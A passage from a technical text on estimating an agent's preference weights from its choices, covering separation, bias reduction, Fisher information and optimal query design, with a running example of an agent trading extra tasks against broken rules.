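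Statistical software often hides the problem. Once θ₂ is well below zero, each Newton step lowers it by about one more unit, until the likelihood improves too little for the program to continue. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) gives an example from a survey about trips to a Texas lake, in which everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had also visited it. After 15 iterations the software reported a coefficient of 15.98 for paying the fee, with a standard error of 602.91. The usual significance test divides the coefficient by its standard error and gives a p-value of 0.98, so an analyst might drop the fee from the model as irrelevant, although paying it perfectly predicted a visit.

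Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, found the same thing in basketball results. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, and the software estimated their strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs at −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, without giving a warning. If an agent refused to break a rule every time, an investigator who trusted such a large standard error could conclude that there is no evidence that the agent minds breaking rules.

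If θ₂ were above −1.05, the agent would refuse B ten times in a row less than 5% of the time. The investigator can therefore use the ten refusals to report −1.05 as an upper limit on θ₂, but the answers set no lower limit.

### Separation

Statisticians call such a pattern of answers *separation*. To define it, take the feature difference d for each acceptance and −d for each refusal, and call the result s. In a query with more than two options, there is one s for each option the agent passed over, equal to the chosen option's features minus that option's. Albert and Anderson distinguished three cases in 1984:

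- In *complete separation*, some direction v has v·s > 0 for every s.
- In *quasi-complete separation*, no direction does that, but some v has v·s ≥ 0 for every s and v·s > 0 for at least one.
- In *overlap*, there is no such v.

Moving the weights along a separating v never lowers the probability of any recorded answer and raises at least one, so the likelihood has no maximum. If the feature differences span the space, a finite estimate exists exactly when there is overlap. In the example, v = (0, −1) gives v·s = 1 for each refusal of B and v·s = 0 for each answer to A, so the separation is quasi-complete. If the agent had also accepted A all ten times, the separation would have been complete and neither weight would have had a finite estimate. The probability that the agent accepts A every time and refuses B every time is about 0.012.

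Separation differs from non-identifiability. The likelihood is constant along an unidentified direction but keeps rising along a separating one, and one unexpected answer can end the separation. Li and Xu point out that a design can identify every weight and still produce separated answers.

For options without features, Ford had found the condition for a finite estimate in 1957. If we draw an arrow from one option to another whenever the agent has picked the first over the second at least once, a finite estimate exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from every option to every other. If the agent picks poem 1 over poem 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, the arrows form a loop and the estimated utilities are equal. If the agent instead picks 1 over 3, no arrow leads to poem 1 and its estimated utility is infinite. Identifiability requires only that comparisons link all the options, regardless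 of which option won each comparison.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) turns Ford's condition into a procedure for sorting pairs of options. If paths lead both ways between two options, the fitted choice probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If a path leads only one way, the fitted probability is 0 or 1, and if there is no path, the data don't determine it. The analyst can then set aside the comparisons with certain outcomes and fit the rest. For models with features, the R package divoRce by Rusch and colleagues uses linear programming to test for separation and identify the variables and answers responsible. It can use exact fractions, because rounding errors can hide a v·s that is exactly zero.

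The investigator can check Ford's condition only after seeing the answers, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) bounds the probability that it will fail. With m options and n comparisons, that probability is at most 2/√m if the expected curvature per comparison in the flattest identifiable direction is at least 2 log(m)/n. The bound is 2% for 10,000 options but 100% for four, so it is useless when there are few options.

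### More queries, priors and bias reduction

The most informative remedy is to ask more questions. The investigator would have to ask B 24 times to bring the probability of seeing only refusals below 5%, or 447 times if the true weight were −5. Offering something in return for the broken rule, as query C does, takes far fewer questions. Since the answers to A are already mixed, a single acceptance of C would make both estimates finite, and the probability of getting no acceptances in ten tries is only about 0.001. However, an agent that would never break a rule, whatever it was offered, would also refuse C, and no finite weight describes such an agent.

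An investigator who can't ask more questions can drop the separated answers and fit the rest, unless the separation is complete, in which case no answers remain. According to *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019), weights not involved in a quasi-complete separation can still be estimated consistently from the remaining answers. Here, the investigator would estimate θ₁ from A and give only an upper limit for θ₂.

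The investigator can also add a term to the log-likelihood that penalises extreme weights. A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian prior centred on zero and reporting the most probable weights. Firth's bias reduction instead adds ½ log det(−H), which falls without limit as the choice probabilities approach 0 or 1. If the investigator asks only queries A and B, Firth's method has the same effect as adding half an acceptance and half a refusal to each query's answers.

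| Method | Weight on tasks (A accepted 7 of 10) | Weight on broken rules (B accepted 0 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 | no finite estimate |
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 1 | 0.58 | −1.63 |
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 3 | 0.81 | −3.28 |
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 10 | 0.84 | −5.25 |
| Bias reduction | 0.76 | −3.04 |

Widening the prior from 3 to 10 barely changes the weight on tasks but moves the weight on broken rules by two units. Li and Xu make the general point that the strength of the penalty mainly determines the size of the estimate along a separating direction.

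Bias reduction has no tuning parameter, and Kosmidis and Firth prove that its estimate is always finite if the feature differences span the space. *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) gives an existence theorem under the same condition. *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) reviews the method for responses with more than two categories and a variant that corrects the estimate's median instead of its mean.

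The drawback is that the method pulls the choice probabilities towards one half, and its finite standard errors can be misleading. In the example, the standard error of θ₂ is 1.52, so the usual 95% interval runs from −6.02 to −0.07. No other set of ten answers to B gives an interval that reaches lower, so if the true weight were −7, the interval would never contain it. Kosmidis and Firth show that every design has weights large enough for this to happen.

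### Answers that come from the prior

A Gaussian prior also returns a single answer along an unidentified direction, such as (−1, 1, 1) in the approval example. Suppose the investigator has enough answers to A, B and C to know their choice probabilities almost exactly, and uses a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation 1 for tasks and for broken rules. The result then depends on the prior for approval:

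| Prior standard deviation of the approval weight | Fitted weights (tasks, broken rules, approval) | Posterior standard deviation of the approval weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.97, −1.97, 0.03) | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0, −1, 1) | 0.58 |
| very large | (−0.5, −0.5, 1.5) | 0.71 |

The first fit describes an agent that is almost indifferent to approval and the last describes one that wants it, but the standard deviations don't reflect this disagreement. In the second row, the uncertainty about approval falls from 1 to 0.58, even though the answers fixed only the sum of the weights on tasks and approval, and the difference between the weights on broken rules and approval. The uncertainty falls because the fit combines these two constraints with the prior's assumptions about tasks and broken rules.

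Refitting with a different prior reveals the problem because θ₃ changes while the sum θ₁ + θ₃ stays at 1. Bias reduction reveals it immediately because the determinant of H is zero for every θ, so the penalty is undefined.

Maystre and Grossglauser use a Gamma prior on the strengths and prove that it gives exactly one maximum for any network, even if the sets of links fall into unconnected groups. The prior is safe for their purpose of predicting clicks on existing links, because no page offers a choice between groups. But an investigator who used the same strengths to compare options from different groups would be relying on the prior.

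### Where concavity fails

Many reward models compute utilities with a neural network. The log-likelihood is still concave in the utilities, but the network's parameters w affect them nonlinearly. If Δ(w) is the utility difference in a query, the Hessian for one answer becomes

−p(1 − p)∇Δ∇Δᵀ + (y − p)∇²Δ.

The second term is zero for a weighted sum of features, but with a network it can be positive in some directions, so training may stop at a local maximum. If training adjusts only the last layer, the layer below supplies fixed features and the log-likelihood is concave again.

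Estimating β and θ as separate factors also destroys concavity. With one feature, suppose the likelihood is highest when βθ = 2. Then (β, θ) = (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both maxima, but the fit is worse at their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), where the product is 2.25. A concave function can't be lower at the midpoint of two maxima. If there is only one β, the solution is to fix it. If two kinds of query share the same weights but have different values of β, the ratio of those values is identifiable and worth estimating. The log-likelihood is concave in the weights for fixed β and in β for fixed weights. Maximizing over each in turn never lowers the likelihood, but it may stop below the global maximum.

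Mixtures fail for a similar reason. If the answers come from two agents with different weights and the investigator doesn't know which agent gave which answer, swapping the agents' weights and their shares of the answers leaves the likelihood unchanged. Halfway between these two solutions, both agents have the same weights, and the fit is usually worse than at either solution. Analysts therefore run the fit from several starting points and keep the best result.

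### How many answers are enough

Li and Xu give recent guarantees for choices between pairs of options when the utility is linear. Suppose the odds of choosing one option over the other never exceed r to 1 in any query. Then, up to logarithmic factors, a finite estimate exists with high probability if the number of answers is at least proportional to r³μq^(3/2), where q is the number of weights and μ measures how unevenly the queries cover the feature space. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so it shows how the required number of answers grows but not what that number is. Li and Xu also prove that without a limit on the odds, every estimator has an unlimited worst-case error for any fixed number of answers, because agents with ever more extreme weights can give the same answers.

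Getting an accurate estimate takes more answers than getting a finite one. Li and Xu prove that the squared error comes within a logarithmic factor and a power of r of the best achievable once the number of answers reaches the order of q^(3/2) to q², depending on the design. They also simulated 3,000 sets of answers to a design with 50 weights. With 50 to 100 answers there was usually no finite estimate, and by about 350 there almost always was. The error did not fall to the Cramér–Rao bound, the minimum for unbiased estimators, until about 1,650 answers. With bias reduction, the error began to approach the bound after about 450 answers, and Li and Xu recommend bias reduction as the more reliable default.

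A repeat of the test used 24 weights and took its queries from a real survey, in which university employees chose between flights that differed in price, emissions, stops and departure airport. The maximum likelihood estimate almost never existed with 48 answers or fewer. It nearly always existed by 192 answers, but its error was still well above the bound.

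## Measuring what a query reveals

An investigator who can collect only a few hundred answers wants the queries that narrow down the weights fastest. The Hessian of the log-likelihood does not depend on the answers, so the investigator can calculate in advance, for any assumed weights, how precise the estimate will be. As before, β is 1 and the agent has weights (1, −2).

### Fisher information and the Cramér–Rao bound

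The *Fisher information matrix* M is the expected value of −H, the curvature of the log-likelihood at the true weights. It is also the covariance matrix of the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's answer. For a query with two options the score is (y − p)d. The answer y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the covariance matrix of the score is p(1 − p)ddᵀ. The information from independent answers adds up:

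M = Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) dₙdₙᵀ.

An answer to query A contributes 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 to the entry for tasks and nothing to the other entries. An answer to B contributes 0.105 to the entry for broken rules. An answer to C contributes 1 to the entry for tasks, 0.25 to the entry for broken rules and 0.5 to each of the two off-diagonal entries.

The *Cramér–Rao bound* uses the information M to set a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. An estimator T of a single weight θ is unbiased if its average over all possible sets of answers is θ, for every value of θ. Differentiating that average with respect to θ shows that the covariance between T and the score is 1. A squared covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances, and the variance of the score is M, so the variance of T is at least 1/M. With several weights, every unbiased estimate of a combination c·θ has a variance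 of at least cᵀM⁻¹c.

With n answers to A, the variance of the estimate of θ₁ is therefore at least 5.09/n, and with n answers to B, the variance of the estimate of θ₂ is at least 9.52/n. With ten answers to each, the standard errors are at least 0.71 for θ₁ and 0.98 for θ₂.

As the number of answers grows, the distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate approaches a normal distribution with covariance M⁻¹, so the bound predicts the estimate's variance well. For small samples, the bound is a rough guide. Ten answers to B have a 28% chance of giving no finite estimate, and the figure of 0.98 doesn't account for this. Biased estimators can also beat the bound. For example, an investigator who always reported −2, whatever the agent did, would have a variance of zero.

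### An uncertain answer and a large difference

The information in an answer increases with both p(1 − p), which is largest when the agent is equally likely to accept or refuse, and the square of the feature difference d. Increasing d often lowers p(1 − p), because a larger difference usually makes the answer easier to predict.

| Extra tasks | Probability of acceptance | p(1 − p) | Information about θ₁ |
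|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.166 |

In the first row, the agent chooses between two identical plans. Its answer is as uncertain as possible, but the investigator learns nothing from it. Offering two tasks is more than twice as informative as offering one, although the agent's answer is more predictable.

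The Stanford course summarizes query selection as measuring where uncertainty is highest. This rule is exact for the course's first example, a model of exam questions that differ only in difficulty. The feature difference in that model is always the same size, so the best question is one the student has an even chance of getting right. When the investigator can also choose the size of the difference, the rule can fail badly.

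### Comparing sets of queries

Each set of queries has its own information matrix, and one matrix may be better for some combinations of weights and worse for others. To rank the sets, statisticians reduce the matrix to a single number. The usual criteria are:

- *D-optimality*: maximise the determinant of M. The volume of the confidence region for the weights is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant.
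- *A-optimality*: minimise the sum of the variances of the weights, which is the trace of M⁻¹.
- *E-optimality*: maximise the smallest eigenvalue of M, which minimises the variance of the worst-estimated combination of weights among those of length 1.
- *c-optimality*: minimise cᵀM⁻¹c, the variance of one chosen combination.

Here are the first three for each pair of the running queries when each query is answered once. If each is answered n times, the determinant is multiplied by n², the eigenvalue is multiplied by n, and the variances are divided by n.

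| Queries | Determinant | Summed variance | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.105 | 12.9 | 0.083 |
| A and C | 0.049 | 29.4 | 0.035 |
| A and B | 0.021 | 14.6 | 0.105 |

With two queries and two weights, the determinant is the product of the two queries' p(1 − p) factors, multiplied by the squared area of the parallelogram that their feature differences span. That area is 2 for B and C and 1 for each of the other pairs. B and C therefore have the largest determinant, even though B's answer is the most predictable of the three.

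Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, use the determinant to compare how many answers different designs need. The *D-efficiency* of a design is the ratio of its determinant to that of the best design, raised to the power 1/K, where K is the number of weights. For A and B this is the square root of 0.021/0.105, or 44%, so reaching the same determinant would take about 2.3 times as many answers with A and B as with B and C.

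By the E-criterion, though, A and B are the best pair. B and C estimate each weight at least as precisely, with variances of 3.4 for θ₁ and 9.5 for θ₂, against 5.1 and 9.5 for A and B. But the errors in their two estimates are correlated. If the investigator overestimates θ₂, the answers to C lower the estimate of θ₁. As a result, the variance of −0.48θ₁ + 0.88θ₂ is 12.1, whereas with A and B no combination with a coefficient vector of length 1 has a variance above 9.5.

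This result depends on the units. If the investigator counted tasks in tens, the smallest eigenvalue would be 0.0029 for B and C and 0.0020 for A and B, so B and C would be the best pair by the E-criterion too. The D-criterion ranks the pairs the same way in any units, because a change of units multiplies every determinant by the same factor. The ranking by sum of variances generally depends on the units, but here B and C are best in any units because no other pair has a lower variance for either weight.

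### When the matrix is singular

C is the most uncertain of the three queries, so an investigator following the rule of greatest uncertainty would ask only C. The determinant of M would then be zero, no matter how many times the agent answered.

If M has zero determinant, some non-zero vector v satisfies vᵀMv = 0, so the log-likelihood has no curvature along v. We saw from the Hessian that this happens only along an unidentified direction. The unidentified directions are therefore the non-zero vectors that M sends to zero, and M is singular exactly when at least one exists.

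For C alone that vector is (1, −2), which is also the agent's weight vector. Answers to C therefore can't distinguish weights of (1, −2) from (2, −4), or from (0, 0), the weights of an agent that does not care about tasks or rules. The overall size of the weights stays unknown, even with β fixed, whenever the investigator uses only queries that the agent accepts exactly half the time, because θ·d = 0 for every such query.

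In the approval example, M sends (−1, 1, 1) to zero, the same direction found earlier from the design matrix. The Fisher information also shows how close a design is to leaving a direction unidentified, which we can't learn by checking only whether the feature differences span the space. Suppose the supervisor gives 1.1 points instead of 1 for the extra task in A. The feature differences then span the space, so all three weights are identifiable. But if the agent cares only about tasks and rules, the estimated approval weight has variance 847/n after n answers to each query. Its standard error is still 0.92 after 3,000 answers, 1,000 to each query. With n answers to a query whose options differ only in approval, the variance is 4/n.

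### The price of a broken rule

Often the investigator does not need the weights themselves, and the trade-off rate r = −θ₂/θ₁ may be enough. For the example agent, this rate is two tasks per broken rule.

For small errors in the weights, the error in the ratio r is approximately a weighted sum of those errors. The *delta method* finds this sum by replacing r with its tangent at the true weights. The derivatives of r there are θ₂/θ₁² = −2 with respect to θ₁ and −1/θ₁ = −1 with respect to θ₂, so the error in r is approximately minus the error in 2θ₁ + θ₂. Its variance is approximately cᵀM⁻¹c with c = (2, 1).

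This c is the feature difference of query C, and 2θ₁ + θ₂ is the log odds that the agent accepts it. With two weights and two queries, the fitted model exactly matches each query's observed acceptance frequency, so only the answers to C affect the estimated log odds for C. The variance is 1/(0.25n) = 4/n, whether the other query is A or B. Asking A and B instead gives a variance of (4 × 5.09 + 9.52)/n, or about 30/n. With 100 answers to each query, the approximate 95% interval for the rate is 1.6 to 2.4 with C and 0.9 to 3.1 with only A and B.

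The investigator still needs a second query besides C. If the agent accepts C 55% of the time, the log odds are 0.2 and the rate is 2 − 0.2/θ₁, so the investigator needs a rough value of θ₁. A modest number of answers to A can provide it, and nearly all the remaining questions can be C.

A ratio of weights doesn't change when all the weights double, so its gradient is always perpendicular to θ, and the queries that measure it are those the agent finds evenly balanced. These queries also have no natural size limit. Four extra tasks for two extra broken rules is as evenly balanced as C, but each answer gives four times as much information about the rate. Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues (1998), in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, found the same thing in transport surveys that measure how much money travellers will pay to save a minute, where the variance of such a ratio has a minimum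 of zero. In practice, the assumption of linear utility limits the size of the queries, since an agent that trades two tasks for one broken rule may not trade two hundred for a hundred.

### Dividing the answers among the queries

So far each query in a pair has had the same number of answers. In general, the investigator must decide what share of the answers to give to each permitted query. Statisticians call these shares *design weights*, which are not to be confused with the utility weights. They usually let the shares be any fractions that add up to 1, and round to whole numbers of answers at the end. The information per answer is then

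M = Σᵢ sᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ,

where sᵢ is the share of query i.

Trying every possible division would be hopeless, but a theorem published by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz in 1960 gives a simple test. For D-optimality, the *equivalence theorem* states that a design is optimal exactly when

p(1 − p) dᵀM⁻¹d ≤ K

for every permitted query, including those that the design does not use. For queries with a positive share, the two sides are equal.

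The left-hand side measures how much the determinant would gain from more answers to that query. The Stanford course shows that adding one answer multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)dᵀM⁻¹d, where M is now the total information collected so far. The average of the left-hand side over a design, weighted by the shares, is always K. If a query scores above K, moving a small share of the answers to it raises the determinant. If no query does, no small change in the shares raises the determinant, and no large change does either, because the logarithm of the determinant is concave in the shares.

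With half the answers on B and half on C, the scores are 1.33 for A, 2 for B and 2 for C. The limit is 2 because there are two weights. No score exceeds it, so no other division among the three queries has a higher determinant. With half on A and half on B, query C scores 14.9, so that design is poor, and giving some answers to C would improve it.

A design that passes the test is optimal only among the permitted queries. If the investigator could also offer four extra tasks for one extra broken rule, that query would score 5.4 against the design that uses B and C, so a better design would include it. The test also depends on the weights used to calculate p, so Atkinson and Woods call such a design *locally optimal*. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) works out when such a design stays optimal if those weights are uncertain.

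Atkinson and Woods note that an optimal design usually needs no more than K(K + 1)/2 different queries, and often only K, in which case a D-optimal design gives each query an equal share of the answers. But a design with only K queries provides no check on the model. Two weights can fit any pair of acceptance rates for B and C that lie strictly between 0 and 1, so we could never tell from the answers that the agent doesn't follow the logit rule. Giving A, B and C a third of the answers each provides a check and still has a D-efficiency of 86%, so it is probably the better choice for an agent that nobody has studied before.

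### The best probability of acceptance

How likely the agent should be to accept depends on what the investigator can vary. Suppose that one feature, such as tasks, can vary by any amount, while the other K − 1 features can vary by at most one unit in either direction.

The investigator can then choose the utility difference z = θ·d first, and set the number of tasks to produce it. Describing a query by z instead of by the number of tasks multiplies every determinant by the same constant, so it does not affect which design is best. Let the other features all differ by a full unit, and combine positive and negative signs, of z as well, so evenly that the off-diagonal entries of M cancel. The diagonal then has one entry equal to p(1 − p)z² and K − 1 entries equal to p(1 − p), and the determinant is

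[p(1 − p)]ᴷ z².

The derivative of log p(1 − p) with respect to z is 1 − 2p, which equals −tanh(z/2). Setting the derivative of the log-determinant to zero gives 2/z = K tanh(z/2), or

z tanh(z/2) = 2/K.

The equivalence theorem confirms that no other design within these limits is better. The solutions are:

| Number of weights K | Utility difference z | Probabilities of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
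| 1 | ±2.399 | 0.917 and 0.083 |
| 2 | ±1.543 | 0.824 and 0.176 |
| 3 | ±1.223 | 0.77 and 0.23 |
| 10 | ±0.643 | 0.66 and 0.34 |

The best probability is never 0.5, because evenly balanced queries leave the overall size of the weights unknown. But the best queries get closer to an even choice as the number of weights grows, because only one of the K diagonal entries is zero when z is zero, while all of them shrink as the answers become predictable.

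Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, developed designs of this kind for marketing, using one attribute to manipulate the response probabilities and a standard experimental design for the rest. Atkinson and Woods obtain the values for K = 2 from a logistic model with two unknowns, the slope and the intercept, and one explanatory variable, such as the dose of an insecticide given to beetles. Schwabe, Graßhoff and colleagues, in *Utility Balance and Design Optimality in Logistic Models*, also find that the optimal paired comparisons are close to utility balance, the common practice of offering options that are about equally attractive.

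For the example agent, K is 2, so the investigator should offer 3.54 extra tasks for one extra broken rule in one query and 0.46 in the other. One answer to each gives a determinant of 0.200, nearly twice that of queries B and C. If tasks come only in whole numbers, the investigator can offer three extra tasks in one query and none in the other (query B), which gives a determinant of 0.186 and a D-efficiency of 96%.

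Toner and colleagues reached the values for K = 1 by another route. They minimised the variance of a single weight while letting every feature vary without limit, and called 0.917 and 0.083 the "magic P's". They also gave a limit on the t-ratio of a weight, its size divided by its standard error, but had no formal proof. One follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the squared t-ratio of any weight is at most

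θᵀMθ = Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)zₙ².

Each term is at most 0.439, which it reaches at z = ±2.399. So with n answers, the t-ratio calculated from the Fisher information cannot exceed 0.66√n, whatever the queries. A t-ratio of 2 requires at least ten answers.

Clark and Toner (1997), in *Application of Advanced Stated Preference Design Methodology*, applied the method to a survey with nine choices between a cheap, slow journey and a faster, more expensive one. They assumed weights of −0.1 per penny and −0.2 per minute. For one respondent, the original survey gave t-ratios of 1.32 for cost and 1.38 for time, compared with a limit of 1.99. After the computer adjusted the journeys, these rose to 1.96 and 1.99, and the t-ratio for the value of time rose from 3.7 to 12.9. But the largest cost difference grew from 40 to 193 pence, and the largest time difference from 20 to 96 minutes. A version that kept the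 differences below 100 pence and within 50 minutes still raised the t-ratio for the value of time to 5.7.

These gains are calculated from formulas at the assumed weights, though Toner and colleagues also report that such a design beat a standard one in a real survey of motorists' parking choices. The formulas leave out a problem that extreme probabilities cause when there are few answers. If the agent accepts a query with probability 0.917, it has a 42% chance of accepting ten times in a row, and an investigator with only those ten answers will have no finite estimate. For query A, the chance of ten acceptances in a row is 4%. The "magic" queries are best once the investigator has enough answers to expect several refusals.

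### Queries with more options

For a query with k options, the information is the covariance matrix of the features under the choice probabilities, as the Hessian already showed. It can also be written as a sum over pairs of options:

M = Σ pᵢpⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ,

with each pair counted once. With two options this is the earlier formula, because p₂ = 1 − p₁.

Suppose the agent chooses among its current plan, the new plan from B and the new plan from C, with probabilities 0.468, 0.063 and 0.468. The Fisher information matrix for one answer has a determinant of 0.056, compared with zero for one answer to any two-option query. For two answers the determinant is 0.222, compared with 0.105 for one answer to B and one to C. By the D-criterion, 100 answers to the three-option query are as informative as about 146 answers split equally between B and C.

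Großmann, Graßhoff and Schwabe write in *A catalogue of designs for partial profiles in paired comparison experiments* that sets of three or four options are often considerably more efficient than pairs, and that larger sets usually add very little. They stress that this comparison ignores the effort of reading more options. People faced with too much information may attend to only a few features, and then the model no longer describes their choices. Großmann and colleagues therefore vary only some of the features within each question, and change which ones vary from question to question. Whether a machine would need this restriction has to be tested.

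### Options without features

If the options are poems or charities, each with its own utility, the same sum can be described by a graph that links options appearing in the same query. When every query is a pair, each link has strength s × p(1 − p), where s is the share of answers the pair receives and p(1 − p) is the uncertainty of the choice. Röttger and colleagues show that M is then the *Laplacian* of this graph, a matrix whose diagonal entries are the total strength of the links at each option and whose other entries are minus the strength of the link between two options. With one utility set to zero, the determinant is a sum over spanning trees, where each tree contributes the product of the strengths of its links.

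With three poems and link strengths a, b and c, each of the three spanning trees has two links, so the determinant is ab + bc + ca. If the poems have equal utilities, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for every pair. Dividing the answers equally among the three pairs gives strengths of 1/12 and a determinant of 1/48. Dividing them equally between only two pairs gives strengths of 1/8, 1/8 and 0 and a determinant of 1/64, so the investigator should compare all three pairs.

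That changes when the utilities are far apart. Suppose they are evenly spaced, and the agent picks the best poem over the middle one and the middle one over the worst, each at least 74.3% of the time. The equivalence theorem then shows that the investigator should never ask the agent to compare the best and the worst. The agent would almost always pick the best, and the other two comparisons already determine the difference between their utilities.

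To link m options, the investigator needs at least m − 1 pairs, and a design with exactly that many must form a tree. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, prove that if such a minimal design is D-optimal, the tree is a path, with each option compared with at most two others and equal shares for all the pairs. They use induction, but the equivalence theorem also gives a shorter argument. In a tree with equal shares, the condition for an unused pair is

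p(1 − p) × Σ 1/[pₑ(1 − pₑ)] ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the links e on the route between the two options. Now suppose one option is linked to three others. At least two of the three must lie on the same side of it in utility, or level with it. Those two are at least as close to each other as the further one is to the central option, so the choice between them is at least as uncertain as the choice on that link. That link alone brings the left-hand side to 1 or more, the second link takes it above 1, and the design fails the test. The same reasoning shows that an optimal path must run through the options in order of utility.

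Larger queries make it harder to search for a design. With 20 options and four in each query, there are 4,845 possible queries. Röttger and colleagues restate the problem with one unknown for each pair of options, 190 in total, and solve it by gradient descent. In their simulations, as the utilities spread out, asking every possible query equally often became less efficient, and the optimal design used fewer of the possible queries. In the extreme case of a path, the investigator compares only options that are neighbours in the agent's ranking, so they must know the ranking before asking the first query.

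## Choosing queries before the utilities are known

The Fisher information in a query depends on how likely the agent is to accept it, which depends on the weights the investigator is trying to estimate. Query C is the best of the running queries for measuring how many tasks the agent would give up to avoid breaking a rule, but only because that number is exactly two, which nobody knows at the start. Sándor and Wedel (2003), in *Differentiated Bayesian Conjoint Choice Designs*, call this a circular problem. The investigator can guess the weights, average over many possible weights, choose queries for the worst case among them, or ask in batches and improve the guess after each batch. As before, β is 1 and the agent's true weights are (1, −2).

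### Guessing the weights

The simplest guess is zero, which makes every probability of acceptance one half and M a quarter of the sum of the matrices ddᵀ. Apart from the factor of a quarter, this is the information matrix of ordinary linear regression, so the investigator can take a design from a standard catalogue. Ferrini and Scarpa (2005), in *Experimental Designs for Environmental Valuation with Choice-Experiments*, report that such designs are also called "utility-neutral".

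A guess of zero exaggerates the value of large differences. Under that guess, an offer of five extra tasks seems 25 times as informative about θ₁ as an offer of one, but for the example agent the offer of five is slightly less informative.

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, replaced the zero guess with reasonable non-zero weights. They swapped and relabelled the levels of the options' attributes to bring the options in each query closer in utility, while trying to keep the attributes uncorrelated. In five designs, this cut the number of respondents needed for a given accuracy by 10–50%. The reduction was smaller when the assumed weights were badly wrong, but still substantial.

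The efficiency lost to a wrong guess depends on how far the utility differences move. Suppose the investigator knows that θ₁ is 1, guesses θ₂, and builds the D-optimal pair of queries for that guess, with the new plan breaking one extra rule in both. For a guess of −1, the new plan has 2.54 more tasks in one query and 0.54 fewer in the other. For a guess of −3, it has 4.54 more in one and 1.46 more in the other. The table gives the D-efficiency of these designs for several true values of θ₂. The last row is for a design that divides the answers equally among offers of 0, 3 and 6 extra tasks.

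| Design | θ₂ = −1 | θ₂ = −2 | θ₂ = −3 | θ₂ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for −1 | 100% | 86% | 56% | 12% |
| Optimal for −3 | 56% | 86% | 100% | 56% |
| 0, 3 and 6 extra tasks | 73% | 79% | 78% | 73% |

An error of one unit only slightly increases the number of answers the investigator needs. With an error of four units, the agent refuses nearly every offer, so the investigator needs more than eight times as many answers as with the best design.

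### Averaging over a prior, or guarding against the worst case

A *Bayesian D-optimal design* replaces the single guess with a prior distribution over the weights. Sándor and Wedel's version minimises the average of det(M⁻¹)^(1/K) over this prior, where K is the number of weights. A computer approximates the average by drawing a set of weights from the prior, typically a thousand times, and evaluating each candidate design at every draw.

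Suppose the investigator considers −1, −3 and −5 equally likely values of θ₂. On average, the design that is optimal for −3 then needs 1.53 times as many answers as the best design for the true weights, and the design that is optimal for −1 needs 3.8 times as many. A design that spreads its offers over 0, 3 and 6 tasks needs 1.34 times as many, because some of its offers are informative whichever value is true.

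In *Designing Conjoint Choice Experiments Using Managers' Prior Beliefs* (2001), Sándor and Wedel based the prior on managers' estimates of customers' preferences and the managers' confidence in those estimates. In their application, the Bayesian design gave standard errors 30–50% lower than a design made by the existing procedure. The latter design would have needed two to four times as many respondents to reach the same precision.

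An overconfident prior can remove much of this advantage. Sándor and Wedel (2003) proposed giving different respondents different questionnaires, each optimised with its own random draws from the prior. In simulations with three attributes of three levels each and a very narrow prior, this reduced the number of respondents needed by 5–15% when the true weights were close to the assumed ones and by 35–55% when they were far from them. Five or six questionnaires gave most of this reduction, and a machine that does not tire could answer all of them.

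The prior also needs to be internally consistent. If an attribute has three levels whose weights must sum to zero, and the analyst gives the first two independent priors with variance 1, the third has variance 2, even though the analyst didn't intend to treat it differently. *Recommendations on the use of Bayesian optimal designs for choice experiments* (2008) argues that some priors in the literature are inconsistent, but finds that Bayesian designs generally do better than utility-neutral ones.

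A *maximin design* needs only a range of possible weights, without probabilities, and maximises the lowest efficiency anywhere in that range. The last of the three designs in the table is best by this criterion, with a lowest efficiency of 73%. Designers usually compare efficiencies rather than raw determinants because an agent with very large weights may give little information under any design. If they compared raw determinants, such an agent would decide the result. A single implausible value at the edge of the range can still determine the whole design.

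### When the guess is wrong

In *D-efficient or deficient?*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested how reliable designs are when the guess is wrong. Simulated travellers chose between two journeys that took 30 to 72 minutes and cost $1 to $22. The aim was to estimate the value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. The researchers built ten designs, and most of the designs that needed a guess used $20 an hour. They tested the eight single-stage designs on true values from $0 to $100.

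The D-efficient design that assumed a value of $20 was the best when the true value was between about $10 and $30, although most of the other designs were nearly as good. It was the worst below $5 and above $40, and its estimates deteriorated badly above $50. A Bayesian design with a prior standard deviation of $6 also broke down at around $50. With a standard deviation of $12, it worked up to about $80, roughly the same limit as for random queries. Walker and colleagues conclude that random queries arguably perform as well as any design, and that efficient designs are worth using only with excellent prior information.

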